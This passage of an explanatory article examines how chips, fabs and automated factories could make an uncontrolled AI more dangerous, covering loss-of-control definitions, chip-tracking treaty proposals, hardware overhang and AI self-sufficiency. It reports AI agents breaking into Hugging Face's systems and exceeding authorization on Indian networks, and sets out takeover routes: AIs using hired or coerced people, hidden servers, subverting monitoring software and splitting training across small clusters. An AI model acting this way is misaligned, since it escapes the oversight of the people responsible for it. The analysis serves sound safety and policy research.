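# Advanced industrial technology and the danger of an uncontrolled AI

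## What loss of control means, and where industry enters the argument

In AI safety, loss of control is a hypothetical situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Most research on it concerns software, including how a model comes to have the wrong goals, how it might conceal them and how its developers could notice in time. A smaller body of work concerns the physical side. AI systems run on processors in data centers that draw power from a grid, and people build, repair and pay for all of it. Some researchers argue that an AI outside human control would be more dangerous in a world with abundant chips, automated factories, advanced materials and cheap access to orbit, because it could grow faster, depend less on people and become harder to stop. Governments already restrict trade in several of these technologies through export controls, which require a license to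 send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers. They wrote most of these laws against rival states, and whether the laws would also hinder an uncontrolled AI is a separate question.

### How high the bar is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, gives a demanding definition of loss of control. In such a scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system that ignores its instructions for an afternoon, then stops when an engineer revokes its access, doesn't qualify because it meets only the first condition.

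Other definitions are less demanding or cover different cases. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control" instead of the clause about cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that older wording and explicitly includes cases where people hand over control passively, without any system working against them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition on the cost of regaining that ability.

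Whether the AI incidents of 2026 count as loss of control depends on how the term is worded. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that by mid-October OpenAI's public list of misbehaving agents had reached 19 cases. The same month, India's cyber-emergency agency announced that AI agents had exceeded their authorization and reached live systems of Indian organizations, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the year's events "significant loss of control" and added that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace", as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

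Russell's claim is defensible under the European wording, at least for the days the July intrusion lasted. It is not defensible under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control of its systems at a cost far below the scale Bengio and colleagues have in mind. The incidents are good evidence that agents take unauthorized actions, but not of an industrial takeover, since the reported cases took place on computer networks and no agent acquired a factory, a power plant or a robot.

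### Why "extremely costly" and "impossible" differ

The two outcomes in the definition are different problems for anyone planning a response, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds its framework on the difference. If regaining control is extremely costly, someone needs to plan the response in advance. Responders first contain the system by cutting off the infrastructure it runs on. They then have to remove it permanently, because otherwise it may resume when the power comes back. Only after that can society repair the damage, including the damage from the containment itself.

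That last item may be the largest. The most extreme response on Gruetzemacher's scale is for authorities to shut down power and production across wide areas, and he expects the resulting loss of medical care, food and water to affect billions of people. He reserves this step for when humanity is about to be disempowered, and little else could justify it.

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so all the useful work has to go into preventing that situation. Gruetzemacher expects these permanent outcomes to range in severity from a bad political order to the complete marginalization of humanity, and does not equate them with extinction.

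Which of the two outcomes people face depends partly on what equipment the AI has. If an uncontrolled AI runs only in data centers that draw on the public grid, people can recover control by turning off the grid, though the blackout could be terrible. If the same AI has its own generators, a stock of spare chips and machines that can install them, the blackout would harm people just as much but leave the AI running. The AI's access to industrial goods is the only difference between the two cases; its goals and intelligence are the same.

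### The argument as a chain

The argument is that an AI pursues aims its operators did not intend, that it needs physical means to act on those aims and to survive, and that advanced industry supplies more of those means. The conclusion can be no better supported than the weakest of these steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The step about unintended aims has the most research behind it. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A badly chosen training target can cause misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good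 data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. That error was harmless, but experts dispute whether the same kind of error in a far more capable system would lead it to undermine human control. Some consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first.

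Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, they judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Their list of relevant capabilities, which they say is incomplete, includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying oneself to new machines. Every item is something software does, and the list does not mention factories, materials or rockets. The physical world enters their account only through the deployment environment, which includes how critical the connected infrastructure is, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. The industrial argument therefore extends the mainstream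 account of loss of control but does not follow automatically from it.

For the step about physical means, the clearest statement is Gruetzemacher's list of what he calls survival dependencies, the infrastructure that an advanced AI would need in order to keep operating:

- data centers, which house the chips
- networks, which carry data and instructions between machines
- autonomous robots, which do physical work
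- production, meaning the plants that make replacement parts and new equipment
- power generation and distribution

The five types of infrastructure are ordered roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down would do, from least to most. Gruetzemacher holds that an advanced AI would need all five to function at global scale, though some of them might be enough for it to survive locally or regionally.

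He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and the claim about robots needs qualifying. Today's AI services operate across the world with almost no robots, because human technicians replace the failed parts. An AI would need robots to survive only if it had lost, or given up, people's cooperation, so the list best describes an AI that has to manage alone. Gruetzemacher also concedes that the list may be hard to use for containment, because responders may be unable to tell which infrastructure the AI depends on and may have to disrupt much more than they would like.

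Advanced industry supplies more of these means almost by definition, but it supplies them to everyone. Abundant chips also run monitoring systems, and automated factories can also replace what an attack destroys. The danger increases only if an uncontrolled AI gains more from the extra capacity than the people opposing it do. That could happen if the AI can put new equipment to use faster than institutions can, or if the equipment removes a weakness that only the AI had, such as its need for people to do physical work. Neither condition holds for every technology, which is a reason to examine each technology separately.

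### Growth, labor and shutdown

"Industry makes a rogue AI more dangerous" bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The growth claim is that industry lets an AI expand faster. More factories can produce more chips, and more chips let more copies of the AI run at once. In the strongest version of the claim, this leads to an industrial explosion, which is accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI-driven research would probably lead to something like this.

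The labor claim is that industry frees an AI from needing people. At the extreme, the AI would be self-sufficient, able to maintain and replace its chips, power supply and machines without human labor. This matters because self-sufficiency would remove a check that nobody had to design, the AI's need for human workers. An AI that still has this need loses its electricity if it eliminates or alienates the people who run its power stations.

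The shutdown claim is that industry makes an AI harder to turn off. One reason is physical, since the hardware may be spread across many sites, hidden or out of reach. The other is social. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterward. A hospital network that cannot schedule surgery without its AI is in that position, and it can get there with ordinary technology and an AI that isn't misaligned.

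Each of these claims can be true without the others. An AI that has bought millions of new chips has grown enormously, but it may depend on human chipmakers more than before because it has more chips that will eventually need replacing. A small robot-run plant that can keep a few machines running indefinitely needs no human labor, yet it may hardly grow at all. A satellite carrying processors would be hard for any police force to seize, but it manufactures nothing. Evidence that orbit is hard to reach therefore doesn't show whether an AI could repair itself there, and people might still be able to cut the power to robots even as the robots improve.

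### What "dual-use" covers

Most of these goods are dual-use technology, meaning they have civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or to cause other large-scale harm. A processor that trains a model to predict protein shapes can also train one to select military targets. Carbon fiber is used in bicycle frames and in the casings of rocket motors. A rocket that launches weather satellites shares much of its engineering with a long-range missile.

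In all of these examples the harmful user is a person or a government, so export officials ask whether an item would benefit the buyer's army or weapons program. For an uncontrolled AI, the relevant question is whether the item would help the system grow, do without human labor or resist shutdown. The two questions often have different answers. A general-purpose warehouse robot has modest military value but bears directly on whether an AI could do without human labor. A precision part for missile guidance ranks high on any control list, though it might do little for an AI that lacks electricity.

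Export licensing is also designed for a different kind of buyer. It stops shipments to named countries or companies, and an AI acting through an ordinary firm in a permitted country would not match any of those names.

The two concerns overlap in places. Gruetzemacher observes that scenarios of AI catastrophe commonly rely on dual-use technologies, and he names engineered pathogens and atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way to build objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. He favors monitoring the production equipment for both, partly because this would also hinder human terrorists. For these two technologies, rules aimed at people and at an AI could be much alike. This is much less clear for chips, robots and rockets, which have enormous civilian markets.

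### Takeover without advanced industry

On a rival view, an uncontrolled AI could do immense harm, and perhaps take over, through software, persuasion and hired people, even if advanced industry did not already exist. Holden Karnofsky gives an early and detailed version of this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, rather than a superintelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer would be left with enough hardware to run many copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming the system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. They would equal roughly 5 to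 10 percent of the world's working-age population in number. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

Karnofsky doubts that unplugging the servers would stop the AIs, though he accepts that it would make things harder for them. Human allies, whether paid, deceived or threatened, could hold property and servers for the AIs, so that on paper everything would belong to people. He thinks a fairly modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of AIs.

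The argument is a thought experiment with some arithmetic. Its largest assumption, which Karnofsky states openly, is that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and he asks what would follow if they did. Industry is also part of his scenario, since the AIs buy computing power, build factories and make robots once they have a secure base. The disagreement with the industrial argument is therefore about whether advanced industry has to be in place before an AI breaks free, or whether an AI could acquire it afterward with money and human help.

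Hired technicians already replace failed chips, so an AI that can pay them has no immediate need for robots. But an arrangement that needs thousands of cooperating people is fragile in a way that a robot workforce is not. Some of them will talk, some will quit, and many would presumably stop once they understood what they were working for. Recruited people seem to be enough for an AI to do great harm, but less clearly enough for it to survive the reaction, especially if the harm falls on the workers who keep the power on.

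If Karnofsky is right, restricting robots or rockets would do little against the opening phase of a takeover, because the AIs he describes rely on ordinary servers and people during that phase. His scenario depends more on chips, since the several hundred million copies exist only because the developer had already bought enough processors to train the first one.

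## How advanced chips multiply an AI and make it harder to track

The processors in Karnofsky's scenario would be AI chips, which are built for the calculations that train and run large models. More chips could run more copies of an AI, and there would be more places where a copy could run unnoticed unless somebody kept count of the chips. The most detailed work on how governments might keep count comes from researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI development altogether.

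### From chips to copies

Developers use AI chips to train a model, to run the finished model (inference), and to run experiments on how to improve the next one. Having more chips helps with all three, as the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in an analysis of American AI policy.

Training an AI model takes far more chips at one time than running it. During training, thousands of chips exchange results as they adjust the same huge set of numbers, called the model's weights. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and any group of chips with enough memory to hold them can run the model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

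Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and can run one copy on 8. When training ends, the same chips can run 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 copies.

The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they would do. A group of 8 chips normally handles many requests at once, so 12,500 copies could work on far more than 12,500 tasks. But identical copies make the same mistakes, and on some problems the last few thousand would add very little.

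The copies would also compete with experiments for chips. If the developer used half the hardware to run 6,250 copies as AI researchers, the other 50,000 chips would give each copy 8 chips for testing ideas. Eight chips are enough for small trials but far too few to train a frontier model. An AI trying to build its own successor would probably run short of chips long before it ran short of researchers, which is the main reason to think abundant chips would speed up its growth.

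Because running an AI takes much less computing power than training it, an uncontrolled AI that only a giant data center could have produced can leave that data center and run on a few servers elsewhere. Its weights could fit on an ordinary disk, since those of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett.

### The regime that Barnett assumes

Barnett asks whether governments that one day decided to restrain AI development would still be able to. To answer, he needs a picture of what restraint would involve, and he takes it from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Barnett is one of those colleagues, so his paper is a stress test of his own group's plan. The plan is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition with these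 main rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in the calculation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
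- Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility.
- Governments restrict research that would make training much more efficient or produce better AI chips.

Running existing models stays legal. The training cap is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The training cap and the cluster limit are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can go undeclared, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming realistic but optimistic efficiency. The owner of such a cluster could therefore train a small model in secret, but training a forbidden one would take two years.

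This arrangement targets companies and governments that might build a dangerous AI, and it would do much less against an AI that has already escaped. The largest cluster that may stay undeclared has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, so an escaped copy could run on hardware that nobody has to report. Barnett acknowledges that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, authorities would have to monitor inference too, down to very small clusters, and that this might prove prohibitively difficult. He therefore puts nearly all the effort into preventing anyone from training such a model.

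In an emergency, a register of clusters would still ease the targeting problem that Gruetzemacher raised, because responders would at least know where the large clusters are.

### How governments could lose count

Barnett first describes the danger from chips that developers and governments already own. Smuggled chips leave no formal sales records, so investigators cannot find them through financial intelligence. Some states may refuse to take part in a treaty, and others may stockpile chips before it takes effect or keep them in military data centers that they won't open to foreigners. Even an honest government has to convince its rivals that it has no hidden chips.

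The danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, not their share of the total. Estimates from the Institute for Progress, reported by the Hudson Institute, put American production for 2026 at the equivalent of roughly 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. If inspectors lost track of only 1 percent of that, about 69,000 powerful chips would be missing, which is well within the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

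A register of today's chips will go out of date if factories outside the monitoring system keep making more. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already distributed, because so few factories make them. That advantage disappears if many more firms and countries learn to make the chips.

Inspectors might also watch the right buildings and still be fooled, because they would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. Scher and colleagues list cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads among the possible methods. They also point out that training, with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could limit a cluster to inference. A determined owner might find ways around these measures. Even if no owner cheated, governments that don't trust the monitors might insist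 on seeing every workload or on switching the chips off, which would eliminate the economic benefit of legal inference.

An uncontrolled AI would find it easier to attack monitoring software than to carry a server into a basement, which it cannot do without human or robotic help. Attacking the software is also closer to what the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face did, so tamper-proof cameras and human inspectors would be worth more against an AI than their cost might suggest.

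Splitting a training run among many small clusters could defeat the system even if no chip went missing. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, then 24 such clusters, each legal and undeclared, could reach it in a month, provided that communication between them caused no delay. The 24 clusters would have cost about $12 million in 2025. In practice, slow links do delay training, but reducing the delay is an active research field, and Barnett notes that frontier companies publish in it. He suggests a stricter memory limit for undeclared clusters, a lower size limit, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

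Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to undo. He calls four reversible: subverted monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and weak enforcement. Losing track of existing chips or new production is "difficult" to reverse. Algorithmic progress, radically new methods, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model are "almost impossible" to reverse.

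These ratings are one researcher's judgment, with no stated method, but most of the reasoning is easy to follow. A government that discovers cheating in a known data center can cut its power. With enough political will, it can also open a hidden facility of its own. Retrieving chips from thousands of small owners is harder, and Barnett goes further in his text than in his table, saying that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

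### The supply chain behind an AI chip

Counting new chips is feasible only because so few companies can make them.

Making an AI chip begins with design. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, though Google and others design their own. A design is information and needs no factory, so this is the easiest step for a newcomer, and probably for a capable AI, to attempt.

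Making a chip from the design requires lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a thin disk of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. As of October 2026, only the Dutch company ASML made EUV machines, according to *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

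Fabrication plants, or fabs, then build up the circuits on wafers in a long series of steps. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimated that most AI chips were made with a single generation of TSMC's process, probably at only two or three plants.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which uses stacked memory chips to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Two or three companies dominated the market for this memory in late 2025. AI chips have so much of it that inspectors could easily tell them apart from phone chips.

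The last major step is packaging, a severe bottleneck, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC ships the vast majority of its Arizona-made chips to Taiwan for its own packaging process, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State*, and aims to have that capacity in Arizona by 2029. Until then, an inspector in Taiwan could count most of TSMC's American-made AI chips along with the Taiwanese ones.

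China is building a second supply chain. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun to produce its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which use an older kind of lithography that prints coarser patterns, and is moving toward limited commercial use. EUV is much further off, as Jo (2026) concludes in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a device from the company Langdao Silex with a claimed output of 15 watts, similar on paper to what Western suppliers had between 2007 and 2012. The company showed it at a trade fair without switching it on, and reportedly needs another three to five years to commercialize it. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine.

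The Institute for Progress expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, which is 1 or 2 percent of the American figure. That is a tiny number for judging who is ahead in AI but a large one for preventing a single dangerous training run, since even the low estimate exceeds the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range. A chip-tracking regime without China would therefore have a serious gap from the start.

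### New plants and new entrants

TSMC is expanding faster than ever. In 2025 and 2026 it built or converted nine fab phases a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that it had nearly 20 fabrication and packaging plants in progress, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion.

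TSMC's largest overseas site is in Phoenix, Arizona, where the company plans six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. In July 2026 it committed another $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. The added money is enough for four more fabs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026). Work on a fifth phase was due to begin on December 4, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026).

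None of this produces chips quickly. TSMC's capacity has grown by only a mid-single-digit percentage each year since 2024, The Daily Upside reports, although its revenue rose 35 percent last year. The second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. A proposed $22.6 billion site in Texas would not make TSMC's 2-nanometer class of chips until 2031, six years after production began in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* stresses that the filing doesn't commit the company to build.

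If TSMC built more plants, inspectors would have more buildings to visit, but the owner would be the same. The American plants are in a country that would have to lead the treaty anyway. They might even simplify matters, because Taiwan's political status makes it an awkward party to any agreement with China, though Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors under a special arrangement.

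Terafab would be a bigger change, because it is a new entrant. SpaceX and Tesla began building it in Grimes County, Texas, in October. The first phase costs $16.8 billion, and later expansion could take the total to $119 billion, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). The companies plan to make, package and test processors and memory in one complex, for Tesla's robots and self-driving taxis and SpaceX's planned orbital data centers.

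Elon Musk, who runs both companies, hopes for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. He put "big error bars" on the date, and he has missed many earlier target dates. Cutting-edge fabs in the United States can take three or more years to build.

If Terafab works, its single fenced site would be easy to watch, but its chips would be harder to trace. Today's AI chips change hands repeatedly between designer and data center, and each transaction leaves records that investigators can use. Chips that go straight from a factory into its owners' robots and satellites would leave far fewer such records, so inspectors would have to be inside the plant.

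Terafab would need ASML's lithography machines, as other advanced chipmakers do, so lithography would remain a bottleneck. When an analyst asked Musk whether SpaceX had ordered any, he thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly. As long as chipmakers depend on ASML, an inspector could count lithography machines even if the number of chipmakers doubled.

Barnett considers the possibility that someone finds a way to make AI chips without enormous plants, so that ASML and TSMC would both stop being bottlenecks at once. He calls it speculative and unlikely in the near term, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

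Barnett recommends keeping the chain as narrow as it is. At a minimum, he wants governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to places that would probably comply with a future inspection regime. Scher and colleagues say the equipment deserves stricter treatment than the chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing new ones for many years. A country that built up a chip industry inside the treaty and then left would therefore be dangerous for a long time. The United States and its allies already restrict such equipment, but their aim is to hold back China.

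This advice conflicts with what governments are paying for. Taiwan's dominance worries them because a war or blockade could cut off their chip supply, and the United States has subsidized the Arizona plants partly for that reason. Barnett doesn't consider this risk when he says his recommendations are relatively cheap. The Arizona plants meet his minimum condition, though, so the conflict is milder than it looks. It would be worse if every large economy insisted on its own complete supply chain.

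### When the same job needs fewer chips

Counting chips makes sense only while dangerous training needs many of them. That number keeps falling because researchers find training methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If the yearly factor is *g*, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 10,000 ÷ *g*ᵗ chips after *t* years, assuming the same kind of chip and the same training time.

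| Years from now | Chips needed at 3× per year | Chips needed at 60× per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 3,300 | about 170 |
| 2 | about 1,100 | about 3 |
| 3 | about 370 | less than one |

Scher and colleagues think a data center with 10,000 H100-class chips is probably easy to find. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. So on the slow path, inspectors would have a fair chance of spotting the job for about two years. The job would shrink to the 16-chip limit for undeclared clusters after almost six years on the slow path, or about 19 months on the fast path.

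The slow path is a reason to start early, because tracking is most effective while dangerous training is still large and conspicuous. With each year of delay, the training that has to be detected shrinks to a third of its size or less. The people running the tracking system could also adjust it as training methods improve. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a separate proposal for international limits on compute, would let an agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

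But they can only lower it so far. If the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. On this view, tracking will eventually fail.

Their answer is to restrict the research itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to it, and propose verifying compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the most fragile part of the plan, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data center, and one good idea can equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.

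A lot depends on whether methods would keep improving as quickly if chips were limited. Researchers discover better methods partly by running experiments, and all the historical estimates of progress come from a period when they had more hardware every year. Cutting off that supply should slow them down. However, Barnett warns that AI systems able to do AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, which his regime leaves mostly unmonitored. An uncontrolled AI with a few thousand copies might do the same, and then train its successor on a cluster too small to attract attention. Neither paper estimates how fast methods would improve under the restrictions.

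The upper estimate, a 60-fold drop in the hardware requirement each year, is hard to believe as a lasting rate, since it would compound to a factor of 216,000 in three years. But even one year at that rate would let fewer than 200 chips do a job that had required a large data center.

Tracking chips therefore delays the danger, but nobody knows for how long. The delay is worth having if governments use it, for example to restrict the relevant research or to find out how to make AI systems safe. A chip register is not enough on its own, because algorithmic progress will eventually make it ineffective.

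### The hardware overhang objection

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains why some people who take AI risk seriously think that limits on AI development could make matters worse. Suppose governments ban progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips continue to improve. The unused potential that builds up during the ban is called a hardware overhang. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities jump toward where they would have been without the ban. Researchers and institutions then have to adapt in months to changes that would otherwise have taken years.

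A commenter on *against argument from overhang risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much training runs could grow over a three-year pause. He assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics cards in that time, each 4 times better than the last, so that the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms could multiply that by another 64, for a total of 4,096. If companies also doubled their largest budgets every year, the first training run after the pause would be roughly 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

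The hardware factor is too high. Nvidia took more than two years to follow its 4090 card with the 5090, so three generations would take at least six years. The factor of 64 for algorithms is easier to defend, since it amounts to a fourfold gain per year, near the bottom of the range that Barnett cites. With a lower hardware factor, most of the jump would come from better methods, so a pause on both research and large training runs would have much less overhang than a pause on training runs alone.

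The essay's own answer is that a pause would shrink all the inputs to AI progress. If AI companies couldn't train larger models, they would buy fewer chips. Chipmakers would then invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would also need time to use up whatever overhang remained, so the jump might be no faster than the rapid progress many people expect without a pause.

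AI Impacts looked for historical precedents for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars, and the record rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the old trend line. AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave in the meantime, and a paused industry stops paying for better inputs.

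The last of these explanations fits AI poorly. Jet engines kept improving because aircraft makers wanted them, whatever happened to racing cars. AI chips also have buyers who don't train frontier models, especially companies that run existing models for customers. A cap only on training would leave that demand in place. TSMC's expansion plans suggest how strong it might be, although TSMC doesn't disclose how much of its orders are for training. *Cruxes for overhang*, another AI Impacts post, contrasts a world where progress catches up completely after a pause with one where it only resumes at its old speed. It places the truth somewhere between the two, without claiming to know where.

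Scher and colleagues propose a treaty designed to prevent much of the overhang. It would restrict research on algorithms and chips, and would allow limits on the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, with enough production to replace worn-out chips and expand the supply modestly. They also want the halt to last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades, rather than end on a fixed date, followed by a rush to catch up.

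If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* describes and rejects an older form of the argument. It held that developers should advance as fast as possible, so that the smartest AIs always needed nearly all the world's hardware and no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. This is hard to defend because training an AI takes far more chips than running one copy of it. In the example of 100,000 chips, the developer never paused, yet there was room for 12,500 copies on the day training ended.

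The objection is strongest against a partial pause, which caps the largest training runs while chip production and research continue. That is also the kind of pause governments would find easiest to agree on. Even the stricter treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and its drafters concede that a country that broke the agreement might need little time to use those chips for a forbidden model. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but the drafters decided that doing so would sacrifice too much.

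## When automated factories could let an AI do without people

The chips and fabs that the treaty would leave in place wear out, and so far only people can repair or replace them. In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, lists the work this takes. Just to stay switched on, a population of AIs would have to maintain power stations, data centers and the machines inside them. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make chips from it, and build new buildings and power plants. Today people do part of the work at every step.

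Machinery reduces this dependence less than one might expect, because even a sector that is 99 percent automated may produce nothing without people. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 percent. Farms have combine harvesters, but if no human could do farm work, the harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve, as they would have in the year 1000. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because most of the output requires both people and machines.

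By Cotra's test, AIs are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Nobody has counted the people whose work today's AIs would have to replace to reach that point, but Cotra guesses tens of millions in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).

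### What the need for workers prevents

An AI's need for maintainers matters most when the risk is human extinction. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

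The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if all 12,000 or so warheads were used. It thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Deliberately producing extremely potent greenhouse gases, however, could make the Earth uninhabitable.

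In both remaining scenarios, the people who maintain the AI would be among the casualties, but the AI would still have work to do, such as reaching communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic. RAND therefore lists four things an AI would need: the goal of extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers", as quoted in The Sociable. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but he doesn't say when.

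Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order some people to kill others, or to make weapons under a pretext, and would not need to hurry. That's a fair objection to treating the need for workers as a permanent barrier. An AI could take power first and build its robots afterward, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Cotra also accepts that AIs might take over the world while still relying on humans for physical work. An AI would therefore need to be able to do without people before it killed everyone, but not before it took power.

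The protection also weakens long before the number of people an AI needs reaches zero. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep the cooperation of something like a functioning country. Cotra observes that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

### AI-directed workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed attempt to work out how that number could fall, though they present it as a rough research note. They expect AI to automate mental work first, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them is expensive to collect. Physical growth would also be slower, because a trained model can run in many copies at once, but even a perfect robot design would take years to turn into millions of robots.

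In the first stage, people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and give advice, while other copies planned the whole factory. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

- Average workers would come closer to the best ones, for a factor of about 2. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
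- Average firms would come closer to the best ones, for a factor of about 3.
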